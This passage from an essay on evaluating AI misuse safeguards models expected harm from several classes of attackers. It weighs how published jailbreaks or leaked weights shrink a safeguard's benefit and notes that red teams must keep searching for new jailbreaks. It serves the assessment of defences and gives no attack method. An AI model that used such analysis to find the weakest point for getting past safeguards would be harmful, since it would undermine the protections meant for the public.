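| Total | 1.7 | | 0.55 |

The safeguard cuts expected harm by about 68 per cent, although it doesn't affect the most capable attackers. A demonstration that someone with the weights can get round it wouldn't change these numbers, which already rest on that assumption. It would still refute a company's claim that the safeguard stops everyone.

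If the weight holders accounted for 2.0 units instead of 0.2, the total would fall only from 3.5 to 2.35, a reduction of about 33 per cent. The safeguard would prevent as much harm as before, but a larger share of the total would come from people it can't stop. If everyone obtained the weights and ran the model without the safeguard, the reduction would be zero.

A published jailbreak could do more damage than a white-box demonstration that nobody can copy. Suppose the jailbreak let opportunists succeed as often as persistent attackers, so that the safeguard blocked only 40 per cent of them. Expected harm in the original example would rise from 0.55 to 1.1, and the share of expected harm the safeguard prevents would fall from 68 to about 35 per cent. Attackers who looked weak when the company tested the safeguard would then cause most of the remaining harm.

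The table also helps the company decide what to fix. Blocking every opportunist would prevent only another 0.05 units of harm, while raising the share of persistent attackers blocked from 40 to 80 per cent would prevent another 0.20. Keeping the weights away from the last two people would prevent up to 0.20, but that is a job for the company's security staff.

### Guessed numbers and ageing budgets

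Nobody has real figures to put in such a table, since companies can count only the misusers they catch. If the example had 500 persistent attackers instead of 50, with the same average harm from each, the safeguard's benefit would fall from 68 to about 48 per cent. A company that wanted to justify a release could probably find plausible numbers to support it.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that people should treat its results with caution if small changes affect the conclusion. They also warn that choosing the most alarming value for every unknown would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

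It can be easier to ask how wrong a guess would have to be before the decision changed. In the example, the safeguard prevents 1.15 units of harm. If weight holders account for w units, its benefit is

1.15 / (1.5 + w).

The benefit falls below half when w exceeds 0.8, four times the original guess. Experts who can't estimate w might still agree on whether it is above 0.8. If they can't agree, the company should admit that it doesn't know whether the safeguard removes most of the risk.

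An attacker's assumed budget also goes out of date, because $30,000 will buy more if AI makes expert work cheaper. A threat model therefore needs a date as well as a description of the attacker. For a hosted model, a developer can repeat its tests as attackers improve, and Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep looking for new jailbreaks online and on the black market. For an open-weight model, the original claim has to allow for better-equipped attackers in the future.

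Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it may in future need to stop attackers more sophisticated than those its bug bounties can simulate. It set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. In October 2026 it reported meeting this goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This is the company's own assessment, and outperforming several hundred bounty hunters doesn't establish that the system can match a state with a large team devoted to the task.
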